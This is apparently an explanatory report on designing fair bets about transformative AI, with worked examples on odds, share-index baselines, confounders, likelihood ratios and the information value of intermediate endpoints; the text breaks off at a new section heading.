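# Fair wagers on transformative AI when background trends move the same measures

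## What a wager on transformative AI measures, and what else moves the measure

A wager on transformative AI is a bet between people who disagree about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* set out how the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used it. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Nobody can settle a bet on a phrase like that, so bettors use a published number that both sides can check later, such as economic growth, a share index, the unemployment rate or a test score. These numbers also move for reasons unrelated to AI, so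 the side that was wrong about AI can win the bet.

### Why people bet, and why they bet on substitutes

People bet on AI largely to make each other state exactly what they expect. LessWrong's *Betting*, a reference page on a web forum where such wagers are common, argues that someone offered a bet should either take it or revise their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. One of the few good excuses for doing neither is doubt that the other side will pay. The economist Alex Tabarrok gave this argument a slogan in the title of his 2012 Marginal Revolution post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. The forecaster Nate Silver had offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of the New York Times, which ran Silver's column, thought the offer was unseemly. Tabarrok replied that the paper ought to require its pundits to bet.

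Bets also leave a public record. Bryan Caplan, another economist, had won 14 bets out of 14 when he wrote *What a Bet Shows* for Bet On It. He concedes that a single win is weak evidence, since anyone can get lucky once, and treats his whole record as the stronger evidence. Nobody can build a record of 14 results from AI bets that each take ten or twenty years, so how well people design each one matters a good deal.

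People now wager substantial sums on AI. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model totaled nearly $10 million, Rocket Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI*. In August 2026, five people staked a combined $300,000 on US economic growth under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI as intelligent as a human being, but a bet on its arrival is hard to settle because people disagree about what counts. If two people had taken opposite sides in 2020 of a bet on "AGI by the end of 2026", both could now claim to have won. In September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was sceptical,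 and told Information Age for its article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. OpenAI has published two definitions, one about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work and one about being generally smarter than humans.

Helen Toner explains in *The term AGI is almost useless* that the differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of them. Current systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so the term no longer refers to one event. She recommends naming concrete milestones instead.

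A bet likewise needs a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides who wins. In 2023 Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could speed up growth enormously, agreed on one, which Caplan published in *Explosive Growth Bet* on Bet On It. Barnett wins if, before 2043, the world's yearly output is more than 30% above its previous peak. In his commentary on the bet, Caplan asks how output could "more than double in a year", a much higher threshold than the agreed 30%, but the written rule applies whatever either man had in mind.

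Any substitute measure leaves something out. Toner notes that some of the people who have thought hardest about this expect huge transformations that might not show up in economic statistics, and she prefers indicators such as energy use. Barnett had allowed for this in an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, which he also wins if world energy consumption jumps by more than 30%. His bet with Caplan has no such clause, so Caplan would win if AI transformed the world but the change didn't show up in measured output.

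### Odds and implied probability

Odds are the ratio between the amounts the two sides risk. Caplan put up $2,000 and Barnett $500, so the odds were 4 to 1, which means Barnett stands to win $4 for each $1 he risks.

If the chance of explosive growth is *p*, Barnett gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $500 with probability 1 − *p*. He breaks even on average when 2,000*p* = 500(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 500/2,500, or 20%. This break-even chance is the bet's implied probability. In general, the implied probability that a side wins is its own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Barnett and Caplan can both expect to profit on average if Barnett believes the true chance is above 20% and Caplan believes it is below. Neither has to think explosive growth is likely. Someone who gives it a 30% chance should still take Barnett's side, even though they would probably lose the bet.

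Losing a bet on transformative AI counts against the loser's forecast to the extent that the other side gave the actual result a higher probability, but it doesn't show that the loser's probability was wrong. Counting the loss against the loser at all assumes that the result came about for the reason the two sides were arguing over.

### A share index that doubles by itself

Suppose someone who thinks AI will make companies vastly more profitable bets in December 2026 that the Standard and Poor's 500 (S&P 500), the main index of US share prices, will double within ten years. The index closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), so the target is about 14,808.

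An index that grows 7% a year reaches 1.97 times its starting value after ten years and passes the target of doubling about three months later, even if AI contributes nothing. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Daily Index Insights* (2026) puts the average rise higher, at 9.1% a year between May 1977 and January 2026, which doubles the index in eight years. With dividends the average is 12.1%, which doubles it in about six. The phrase "the market doubles" leaves open whether dividends count, and this ambiguity can shift the expected date by two years.

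That average rate of rise is the index's drift. A measure's baseline is how we would expect it to move without transformative AI. For a share index, the baseline is mostly drift, part of which is inflation. An unemployment rate doesn't tend to climb for decades as a share index does, so its baseline is closer to a range within which it fluctuates.

Drift is an average, and the gain over any particular decade can be far from it. According to YCharts' *S&P 500 10 Year Return*, the index's average ten-year gain without dividends is 120%, which is more than a doubling, and its gain over the ten years to January 2026 was 258%. But the index's year-end levels since 1960 give 56 overlapping ten-year periods, and it doubled in only 30 of them. It doubled in no period that ended between 1970 and 1983 and in every period that ended between 1984 and 2005. It then failed to double in the next twelve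 periods and doubled in the eight after that. Because the results cluster in such long blocks, the 56 periods amount to only a handful of independent trials, and "a bit over half" is only a rough guide. Even so, the index has doubled often enough without AI to make the bet a poor measure of it. AI had nothing to do with the run of doublings that ended in 2005, yet someone who bet on a doubling at the end of any year from 1974 to 1995 would have won, whatever they believed about technology.

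### How the wrong side wins

A bet on transformative AI works if the side that expects it tends to win when it arrives before the deadline (the with-AI case) and to lose when it doesn't (the no-AI case). Ordinary AI products may keep improving and selling even in the no-AI case.

The wager can fail in either case. In the no-AI case, the trend may push the measure past the threshold anyway, so the bet pays the side that expected AI. The share bet above is exposed to this trend error. In the with-AI case, there may be a hidden-effect error, where a recession, a war or a change of policy holds the measure down while AI is transforming a large part of the economy, so the bet pays the sceptic.

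A confounder is anything other than AI that can move the measure enough to decide the wager. The share index has many. It first closed above 7,800 in October 2026, when an AI rally lifted it while high interest rates weighed on the rest of the market, as Steve Randall reported in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*. Eight weeks later it was at least 5% lower, after a sell-off in AI shares. Xinhua reported that on 1 December, the day of the 7,404 close, AI shares were climbing again, attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz pushed oil up by nearly 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that month at almost 90%. Nobody can say with any confidence how much of that day's 0.8% gain came from AI. Separating AI's effect from the others is harder over ten years, because AI investment may itself affect interest rates and energy prices.

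Economic output also has confounders, and AI could cause some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* records what economists expected if AI progressed rapidly. Some raised war, unrest or social collapse as outcomes that would reduce growth. Others pointed out that many people might leave the workforce, which would probably lower measured output. The sceptic could then win a bet on growth because AI had changed so much. That result would seem to come from the choice of measure rather than bad luck, since output would rise in some worlds transformed by AI and fall in others.

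Which side a confounder helps depends on the measure. A recession hurts the side that expects transformative AI if the bet is on shares or growth. If the bet is that AI will push unemployment above some level, the same recession may win it for that side even if AI has displaced no workers. Recoveries can also distort bets on growth, because output that has just collapsed can grow very fast merely by returning to its earlier level. Caplan and Barnett dealt with this by measuring growth from the previous peak, so a rebound alone cannot trigger payment.

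Wars and interest rates don't make a model better at puzzles, so a bet on test scores would avoid those confounders, but a high score doesn't establish that AI has transformed the economy. Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning problems, and the foundation that runs the test replied that it saw meaningful progress and was not claiming AGI. Walsh told Information Age that the test covers one specific part of intelligence. Bettors seem to face a trade-off between the measures closest to what they care about, such as growth, which have the most confounders, and measures with fewer confounders, which need a further argument to connect them with the economy.

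### The answer comes late

Behind their bet, Caplan and Barnett disagree about whether AI can remake the economy or whether, as Caplan thinks, permits, politics and scarce resources will hold it back. That question may take decades to answer. The bet runs until January 2043 unless growth explodes sooner, and it is cancelled if either man dies before it is settled. An answer in 2043 will be of little use to anyone who had to choose a career, an investment or a policy in 2026.

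One remedy is to bet on an intermediate endpoint, which is an earlier, checkable result that people use as evidence about the long-run question, such as a test score next year or the growth rate in 2030. The result has to be more probable under one answer to that question than under the other. Suppose Caplan and Barnett had both been confident that some model would master ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, whatever happens to the economy by 2043. They could have bet on the date and settled promptly, but Astra's score would have given them no reason to change their forecasts of growth.

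Ordinary results can also fail to favour either side. If Barnett expects the take-off in the late 2030s, he and Caplan both predict normal growth in 2030, so Caplan can't count it in his favour. An early result helps to judge between the two views only if they predict different results, so each side has to state its prediction in advance.

### What "fair" means

In this report, a wager is fair if its odds lie between the two sides' probabilities and its result depends mainly on what they disagree about. The odds need not be even, and the two sides need not have the same chance of winning. Odds between the two probabilities let both sides expect a profit. The requirement about the result is harder to meet, and a bet can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

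Some invented figures for the doubling bet illustrate this. A sceptic gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and an optimist gives it 60%. Both think the index has a 55% chance of doubling if it doesn't arrive, roughly in line with the index's past record, and a 90% chance if it does. The sceptic's overall probability of a doubling is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55, or 62%. The optimist's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 76%. They differ by 40 percentage points on AI but by only 14 on whether the index will double. At even odds there would be no bet, because both would want to back the doubling.

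They could still agree on an implied probability of 70%, with the optimist staking $7 to win $3, and both would expect to profit. But the sceptic estimates that about seven in ten of the doublings that cost him his $3 would happen in the no-AI case, where he was right about AI.

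## Setting odds and thresholds when the measure would rise without AI

The sceptic in the ten-year doubling bet would mostly pay out in cases where he had been right about AI. Bettors can fix such a wager by separating their beliefs about transformative AI from their beliefs about how share prices would move without it, and then picking a threshold that ordinary growth would rarely reach.

### From a belief about AI to a probability for the criterion

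Let *a* be the probability that one party gives to transformative AI arriving by the deadline. Let *s* be the chance that the measure meets the resolution criterion in the with-AI case, and *b* the chance that it does so in the no-AI case. The criterion can come true in two ways. Either AI arrives and the measure passes the threshold, which has probability *a*·*s*, or AI doesn't arrive and the measure passes anyway, which has probability (1 − *a*)·*b*. The party's probability for the criterion is the sum:

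P = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*b*

Rearranging gives P = *b* + *a*(*s* − *b*). Someone certain that AI won't arrive gives the criterion a probability of *b*, and each percentage point added to the probability of AI arriving raises that by (*s* − *b*) of a point. So if two people accept the same *s* and *b*, their gap on the criterion is (*s* − *b*) times their gap on AI. In the ten-year bet, *s* was 90% and *b* was 55%, so a 40-point disagreement about AI became a 14-point disagreement about the index.

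The likelihood ratio *s*/*b*, the probability of a result in the with-AI case divided by its probability in the no-AI case, determines how far a win for the optimist should move an onlooker. The difference *s* − *b* determines how much room the two sides have to agree on odds. A threshold that makes one of these large can leave the other small.

It is easy to confuse *a* with *s*, because a low value of either can lead to the same forecast. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, and still expected US output and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. Those two answers don't show how much they thought rapid progress would affect output if it came, so anyone who wants to bet against them on growth should ask.

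### A five-year bet on the index

Suppose two sides bet on where a share index will stand in five years. They agree that its average log growth would be 7% a year with a volatility of 16% without transformative AI, and 20% with a volatility of 25% with it. These figures are illustrative, and AI might not lift share prices at all.

Log growth is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new level and the old one. It adds up from year to year, and a doubling always equals 0.693. Volatility is the standard deviation of a year's log growth. If the years are independent, total log growth over five years has an average of 5 × 0.07 = 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.16 × √5 = 0.358. A doubling is then (0.693 − 0.35)/0.358 = 0.96 standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the chance that the index at least doubles is 17%. With AI, the average total is 1.00 and the standard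 deviation is 0.559, so a doubling is 0.55 standard deviations below the average and the chance of at least doubling is 71%.

The table repeats the calculation for higher targets. Its last two columns show what someone who began with a 20% probability of transformative AI should believe once the result is known.

| Level after five years | No-AI case (*b*) | With-AI case (*s*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI if reached | Probability of AI if missed |
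|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the start | 17% | 71% | 4.2 | 51% | 8% |
| Three times | 1.8% | 43% | 24 | 86% | 13% |
| Four times | 0.2% | 24% | 130 | 97% | 16% |

The fifth column comes from multiplying odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51%, and multiplying them by 130 gives about 32 to 1, or 97%.

A quadrupling would settle the argument for most people, but the index fails to quadruple in about three out of four cases with AI, and that failure moves the onlooker only from 20% to 16%. A doubling would be weaker evidence of AI, but the onlooker would learn more if the index failed to reach it. A target near doubling also leaves the most room for a bet, because on these assumptions *s* − *b* is largest at 2.07 times the starting level.

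The wording of the deadline also changes these numbers. If the index only has to double at some point during the five years, rather than be doubled at the end, a brief spike is enough for the optimist to win. The optimist's chance of winning rises to 25% without AI and 81% with it, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.2 to 3.3.

### Odds that divide the expected gain equally

Suppose an optimist gives transformative AI a 50% chance within five years and a sceptic gives it 5%. Both put the chance of the doubling at 71% with transformative AI and 17% without it. The optimist's overall probability of the doubling is then 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.17, or 44%, and the sceptic's is 0.05 × 0.71 + 0.95 × 0.17, or 20%.

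The midpoint between the two probabilities is 31.72%. At that price, in a pot of $100, the optimist stakes $31.72 and the sceptic $68.28. The optimist expects to collect the pot 43.86% of the time, for an average gain of $43.86 − $31.72 = $12.14. The sceptic expects to collect it 80.43% of the time, for an average gain of $80.43 − $68.28 = $12.15, with the one-cent difference due to rounding. The gains match because each side's expected profit is the distance between its own probability and the price, and the midpoint is equally far from both.

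Anyone who read the 31.7% as the chance of transformative AI would be misled, because more than half of it is the 17% chance that shares would reach the threshold without AI. Solving the formula for *a* gives *a* = (P − *b*)/(*s* − *b*), which is 27.5% here. The bet breaks even for someone who puts the chance of transformative AI at 27.5%, halfway between 5% and 50%.

Setting the odds at the midpoint of the two sides' probabilities gives each side a reason to lie. If the optimist claims to believe 30% instead of 44%, the midpoint drops to about 25% and his expected gain on the same pot rises from $12 to $19. *Even Odds*, a forum post, defines a fair bet as one where both sides expect the same profit, and derives stakes that remove this incentive. Let *p* be the optimist's probability that the criterion comes true, *q* the sceptic's probability that it doesn't, and *d* the most that either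 will risk. The optimist stakes *d*(*p*² − (1 − *q*)²) and the sceptic stakes *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²).

With *d* at $1,000, the optimist puts up $154 and the sceptic $332, still at the midpoint price, and each expects to gain $59. If the optimist now claims 30%, he gets a better price, but the stakes shrink to $52 and $157, and his expected gain by his real beliefs falls to $40. The drawback of the method is its small stakes. A commenter who tried it in a betting thread reported that two prominent users gave it up for that reason. Another pointed out that the two sides can make a second bet with the money left over, and that knowing this changes what they have reason to say in the first one.

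A bet can be fair without giving both sides equal expected profit. *Jakub Halmeš's Shortform* works through a bet priced at the midpoint of 30%, and a commenter objected that any price between 21% and 39% would have been fair, since both sides would willingly accept it. That seems right, and the midpoint is useful mainly because it settles the price without haggling.

By the sceptic's own reckoning, 82% of the doublings that cost him money would happen in the no-AI case. The share falls to 45% for a tripling and 13% for a quadrupling, so he should prefer a high target if he wants to lose only when he is wrong. But the two sides' probabilities of a quadrupling are 12.3% and 1.4%, and betting at the midpoint of 6.9% means he has to put up $93 of every $100 in the pot for an expected gain of $5.47.

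### When the two sides disagree about the baseline

So far both sides have accepted the same *b*. Often they won't, since people who disagree about AI may also disagree about shares. If the optimist believes *a*₁ and *b*₁, the sceptic believes *a*₂ and *b*₂, and they still share *s*, the gap between their probabilities for the criterion is

(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*s* − *b*₁) + (1 − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

The first term is their disagreement about AI and the second is their disagreement about the baseline. In the doubling bet the weights are 0.54 and 0.95, so a point of disagreement about ordinary share returns counts for nearly twice as much as a point of disagreement about AI.

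Suppose the sceptic thinks shares have a 27% chance of doubling without AI. His probability for the criterion rises from 20% to 29%, and the gap between him and the optimist narrows from 24 points to 15. If he put the chance of doubling without AI at 42%, the gap would disappear and the two would have nothing to bet on, although they are still 45 points apart on AI. Conversely, two people who both give AI a 20% chance but put *b* at 10% and 30% would give the doubling 22% and 38%. They could easily agree on a wager and call it a bet on AI, although they disagree only about how the stock market would do without it.

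As a precaution, each side can write down all three numbers before discussing odds. If their values of *b* differ by much, they can look for a record that both accept, or raise the threshold until both values are small. With the threshold at four times the starting level, changing *b* from 0.2% to 1% moves the sceptic's probability by less than one percentage point, while the disagreement about AI still makes a difference of 11 points.

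### How often the index has doubled in five years

The record for US shares is long enough to check the assumed 17%. DQYDJ's *The S&P 500 Annual Return Rankings Calculator* lists returns for every year from 1872 to 2025, using an older index before 1957. Those years make 150 overlapping five-year windows. The number that contain a doubling depends on what counts as the index.

The last column below gives the chance of a doubling from the bell-curve calculation. The calculation still uses a volatility of 16%, and its drift comes from the long-run averages in a study of the same data by The Measure of a Plan, a personal-finance site. From 1871 to 2023 the index grew 4.7% a year without dividends, 9.2% with them, and 6.9% with dividends and after inflation. These figures imply that prices alone grew about 2.5% a year after inflation.

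| What counts as the index | Windows that doubled, of 150 | Share | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 14 | 9% | 10% |
| Prices and dividends | 40 | 27% | 24% |
| Prices only, after inflation | 7 | 5% | 6% |
| Prices and dividends, after inflation | 22 | 15% | 16% |

The agreement is surprisingly close, which suggests the simple calculation is good enough for a doubling. The assumed *b* of 17% is near the historical figure for dividends after inflation and almost twice the figure for prices alone. It could still be right for a bet on prices, because the index has risen faster in recent decades. On DQYDJ's figures, prices alone grew by an average of 9.1% a year from 1976 to 2025, which would put *b* at 24%. With *s* held at 71%, using the 9.1% average instead of the 4.7% average lowers the likelihood ratio from about 7 to 3, so the two sides could easily spend more time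 debating the assumed growth rate than AI.

Average returns also overstate the typical result, because a few very large gains pull the average up. *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* points out that an asset with an expected return of 7% a year doubles in ten years only "in expected terms". With a volatility of 17%, it has about a 38% chance of doubling in that time, and its median outcome is roughly 1.7 times the starting value. In the five-year example, log growth of 7% corresponds to an average yearly return of about 8.6%. A bettor who found 8.6% in a table and used it as the log growth would get a *b* of 23% instead of 17%.

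These windows overlap, as the ten-year periods did. In *Historical U.S. Equity Returns for a 5-Year Horizon*, LeCompte counts 149 of them as only 29.6 independent windows. The price doublings are clustered, since four of the 14 ended in consecutive years, from 1997 to 2000, and none ended between 1959 and 1985. If the evidence amounts to about 30 trials, an observed rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 25%.

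A single month can reverse the result. According to YCharts' *S&P 500 5 Year Return*, the index gained 109.2% over the five years to October 2025 and 89.1% over the five years to November. The index barely moved that month, but the later period started from a price about 11% higher, because the market had risen in November 2020. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Equities December 2025* (2025) lists a five-year gain of only 82.25% by the end of December. Bettors can reduce this effect by comparing averages over several months at each end. They should also specify how to settle a near miss. In the five years from 1943 to 1947, an investment grew to 1.99996 times its original value, including dividends, by DQYDJ's rounded figures. More precise figures might make that a forty-first doubling.

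None of these windows quite matches the no-AI case a bettor needs in December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Meta made up almost 30% of the S&P 500, so a sell-off in AI shares would sharply lower the index. Investors have already paid for some of the growth they expect from AI. If that growth doesn't come, the index may do worse than it did in decades when share prices didn't include it, and *b* would be lower than the record suggests. Option prices offer a baseline that reflects current conditions, but they also include the chance of transformative AI.

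### Why quadrupling is harder to price

The bell curve gave a quadrupling a 0.2% chance without AI, and the likelihood ratio of 130 depends almost entirely on that figure. Raising the volatility from 16% to 20% increases the chance of a doubling only from 17% to 22%, but makes a quadrupling five times as likely, at 1%. Drift matters nearly as much. The chance of a quadrupling is 0.07% if log growth is 5% a year and 0.44% if it is 9%, so the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 55 to 330 on assumptions that both sides might find reasonable.

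The historical record is too short to show how likely a quadrupling is without AI. None of DQYDJ's 150 windows contains a quadrupling on any of the four measures, and the largest rise was to about 3.5 times the starting value. But only 30 or so of the windows are independent, and if the true chance were 2%, that many windows would contain no quadrupling more often than not. At 2% the likelihood ratio would be 12, and someone who began at 20% would move to 75% after a quadrupling, well short of 97%.

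Calendar-year windows miss at least one case. *Real Stock Market Average Annual Returns, 1871-2001* (2007), a table on an investor's blog, uses windows that start in every month. Its best five-year window returned 33.2% a year after inflation, including dividends, which compounds to a little over fourfold. The table is weak evidence because its column headings are off by one place, but the figure is plausible for a window that began near the bottom of the Great Depression. The Measure of a Plan records a gain of 50.3% in August 1932 alone.

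The bell curve itself may also be a poor fit, because daily share returns have fat tails, meaning extreme moves happen more often than a bell curve with the same standard deviation allows. Researchers disagree about how far this fades over longer periods. *The impact of big winners on passive and active equity investment strategies* (2022) treats returns over quarters or years as close enough to normal to model them as the example above does. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) tested about 17,000 observations of the S&P 500 using kurtosis, a statistic that rises with the weight of the tails. Kurtosis was not much lower for monthly returns than for daily ones, as it should have been if the tails thinned out with time. Putting the days in random order did lower the monthly kurtosis, which suggests that the tails persist because turbulent days cluster together and don't average out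 as independent days would.

*Realized Skewness and Kurtosis* (2017) gives a similar explanation for the fat tails of annual returns, attributing them almost entirely to the clustering of volatility. It also found that annual returns are skewed to the left, so the extreme years are more often crashes than booms. Neuberger and Payne, in *The Skewness of the Stock Market at Long Horizons*, likewise found a large skew, and traced part of it to how volatility tends to change after prices move. This is mildly reassuring for a bet on a quadrupling, since the fat tail is mostly on the downside. A *b* of 1% or 2% would still be prudent, with 0.2% as a lower limit.

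### Taking out inflation and a fixed trend

A bettor can also change what the wager measures, most simply by adjusting for inflation. This means dividing the final level of the index by the factor by which consumer prices rose over the same period, then comparing the result with the starting level. In the five years from 1979 to 1983, an investment in the S&P 500 with dividends grew to 2.22 times its starting value, according to US500's *S&P 500 Returns By Year*. Consumer prices rose by half, so its purchasing power grew only 48%. An inflation clause would have turned a win for the optimist into a clear loss. Over the whole record, the same adjustment cuts the number of price doublings from 14 to 7.

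Adjusting for inflation removes only part of the drift, because shares have also grown in real terms for as long as records have been kept. The parties also have to name the price index, since indexes can diverge. If AI made many goods cheaper, the adjustment would raise the measured gain. The optimist would probably want this, but it is worth agreeing on beforehand.

Next, the two sides subtract a trend. They choose a growth rate, extend it to the deadline, and require the index to finish some distance above the trend. In the example, a trend of 7% log growth reaches 1.42 times the starting level after five years. If the index must reach twice the trend for the optimist to win, the target is 2.84 times the starting level. The index reaches that target 2.6% of the time without AI and 47% of the time with it, a likelihood ratio of 18.

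For a single fixed date, a target tied to the trend is equivalent to a higher threshold, but it becomes useful when the date can vary. Without AI, a plain doubling has a 17% chance after five years and a 51% chance after ten, so each extension of the bet makes it easier for the optimist to win. A target tied to the trend keeps rising to offset this. However, the parties have to agree on the trend. Compounded over five years, the long-run averages with and without dividends differ by nearly 30% of the starting level, so the disagreement about *b* becomes a disagreement about which trend to use.

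The parties could avoid some of that by comparing shares with short-term government debt, whose returns already reflect current inflation and interest rates. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills* shows that shares, including dividends, had log growth of 9.1% a year from 1928 to 2018, and three-month Treasury bills 3.3%. Subtracting the bill return removes a bit over a third of the drift. Investors earned the remaining 5.7 points for holding a riskier asset, and they would still expect some such reward without transformative AI.

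### Previous peaks and past records

Caplan and Barnett measure growth from the previous peak, which keeps a recovery from counting as new growth. If output drops from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown nearly 18% in that year but not at all from its peak. The rule measures how far the new level exceeds the highest level reached by some earlier date, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets at one year before the quarter in question.

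Shares after 1929 show how much the choice of baseline can matter. According to NYU Stern figures, an investment in shares, including dividends, nearly tripled between the end of 1932 and the end of 1936, but finished only 1% above its level at the end of 1928. An optimist who entered at the bottom would have done very well if the bet measured growth from the starting date, but would have gained almost nothing if it measured growth from the previous peak.

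The rule does not correct for ordinary drift, because a measure that grows every year sets a new peak every year. It can also understate real growth. If the previous peak was 100 and AI lifted output from 85 to 105 in one year, output would grow by 24%, but the rule would record 5%. An optimist who thinks AI may arrive during or just after a slump should ask for better odds in return for accepting the rule.

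A stricter design requires the new gain to exceed the largest on record over a window of the same length, perhaps by a stated multiple. For prices alone, the year-end record is 3.14 times the starting level, set from 1995 to 1999. If the next five years are drawn from the same process as the past and there are about 30 independent past windows, the chance that the new gain is the largest of all 31 is 1 in 31, or about 3%. This estimate doesn't depend on whether gains follow a bell curve or have fat tails. The calculation from drift and volatility gives 1.3%, which is of the same order of magnitude.

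The record is higher with monthly windows than with yearly ones, and higher with a long history than with a short one, so beating it is a much weaker test for a measure with only 20 years of data. A record set during a rebound or a war may also be a poor guide to normal conditions. Requiring a multiple of the record excludes most of the with-AI cases. In the example, the index passes the 3.14-times mark in 40% of them, and any multiple above one lowers that share further.

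### Comparing an exposed group with an unexposed one

The designs above all compare a measure with its own past. Bettors can instead compare two similar groups over the same period, one that AI should affect strongly and one that it should affect less. They record both at the start and settle on how much the first has changed relative to the second. The groups might be two sets of companies or workers in two sets of occupations. If shares in the companies more affected by AI rise 60% and the others rise 20%, the first group has gained a third relative to the second. A crash that then takes 30% off both leaves that ratio unchanged.

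Comparing the two groups removes only the shocks they share, and it adds the shocks specific to each. High interest rates, for example, may hurt fast-growing technology firms more than they hurt supermarkets, so a bet on the gap would depend partly on the central bank's decisions. If the groups are equally volatile, the comparison reduces noise only when the correlation between their yearly movements is above 0.5. If both have a volatility of 16% and the correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a volatility of 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, that rises to 17.5%, and the bettors would do better to use one group alone.

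Transformative AI would, almost by definition, spread beyond one group. If it raised profits or displaced workers everywhere, the gap between the groups could shrink even as the economy was transformed, and the sceptic would win the bet. The design therefore seems best suited to the early years, when AI has reached some firms and occupations but not others. The parties also have to decide at the start who belongs to each group, because a list of "AI companies" drawn up at the deadline will be biased towards those that did well.

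### Cancelling the bet after a shock

Finally, the parties can agree to cancel the bet and return the stakes if certain events occur, such as a recession declared by an official committee or a war that closes a particular shipping route. A workable clause specifies the event, the institution whose announcement counts, and the dates between which the clause applies. Without those details, the losing party has an incentive to claim that a cancelling event has occurred.

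The longer a bet runs, the more likely such a clause is to cancel it. If the named event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the clause cancels 41% of five-year bets and 65% of ten-year ones. It also changes the odds on the bets that survive. Excluding periods with a recession removes many of those in which shares did badly, so a doubling becomes more likely in the no-AI cases that remain. In the extreme case where the index never doubles in a period with a recession, *b* rises from 17% to 29%. Since *s* can't exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio is then at most 3.5, down from 4.2 without the clause.

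AI might also cause the event that cancels the bet. If it put enough people out of work to start a recession, or set off a conflict between states, a clause meant to remove noise would cancel the bet in the very cases where the optimist had been right. The parties could exempt shocks that AI causes, but then someone would have to decide what caused a recession, and economists can argue about that for decades. It is probably better to cancel only for events that AI is very unlikely to cause, such as a large earthquake or the statistics agency dropping the series, and to account for other shocks in the odds.

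## When an early result tells us about the long-run question

Two people who bet on an intermediate endpoint need a way to judge how much, if at all, the early result bears on the long-run question.

### How much an answer reduces uncertainty

Take someone who gives transformative AI by 2045 a probability of *p*. Entropy measures how uncertain they are:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

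With base-2 logarithms, H is measured in bits. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.722 bits at 20%, and 0 when the person is certain either way.

Let *q* be the probability this person gives to the endpoint happening. Let *p*₁ be the probability they would give to transformative AI if the endpoint happened, and *p*₀ the probability if it didn't. The value of information is the amount by which they expect their entropy to fall when they learn the answer:

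Value of information = H(*p*) − *q*·H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)·H(*p*₀)

Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their probability on average, so *q*·*p*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*p*₀ must equal *p*. Any three of these four probabilities therefore determine the fourth.

Suppose *p* is 20% and the endpoint is a growth surprise, in which US output finishes some year before 2031 at least 6% above its previous peak. Our forecaster thinks this is 10% likely and would raise *p* to 60% if it happened. Then *p*₀ is (0.20 − 0.10 × 0.60)/0.90, or 15.6%, and the value of information is 0.7219 − 0.1 × 0.9710 − 0.9 × 0.6236, which is about 0.064 bits.

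Now suppose the endpoint is a routine test that AI models will probably pass if existing trends continue. The forecaster thinks a pass is 90% likely and would raise the long-run forecast only to 21% after seeing a pass, but would lower it to 11% after a failure. The value of information is 0.7219 − 0.9 × 0.7415 − 0.1 × 0.4999, or about 0.005 bits. The growth surprise has roughly fourteen times that value, although it probably won't happen.

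The routine test has the same fault as the bet on a doubling of the share index, because the background trend is usually enough to produce the result. On these numbers, the models pass in 94.5% of with-AI cases and 89% of no-AI cases, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. The growth surprise occurs in 30% of with-AI cases and 5% of no-AI cases, a ratio of 6.

An informative answer can leave someone less certain than before. When the growth surprise moves the forecaster from 20% to 60%, their entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. The formula still gives a positive value because it averages over both answers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the size of the change in belief with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The two methods give the same average if the probabilities are consistent. By the second method, almost nine-tenths of the value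 of asking about the growth surprise comes from the case where it happens, which has a one-in-ten chance.

McCaslin and colleagues also divide the result by H(*p*), because a forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. On this measure, the growth surprise would resolve about 9% of the forecaster's uncertainty, and the routine test well under 1%.

The same calculation helps in choosing the threshold for the five-year share bet. For an onlooker who starts at 20%, a doubling threshold provides 0.15 bits of information, a tripling 0.17 and a quadrupling 0.11. Tripling is therefore slightly more informative than doubling, though doubling leaves more room to agree on odds. If the chance of a quadrupling without AI is really 2%, the quadrupling threshold provides only 0.07 bits.

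The units are worth checking in any code borrowed for this. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives a short program that labels its output as bits but takes logarithms to base 10, so it would return 0.019 for the growth surprise. This does not affect the ranking of endpoints.

### A bet also needs a disagreement about the endpoint

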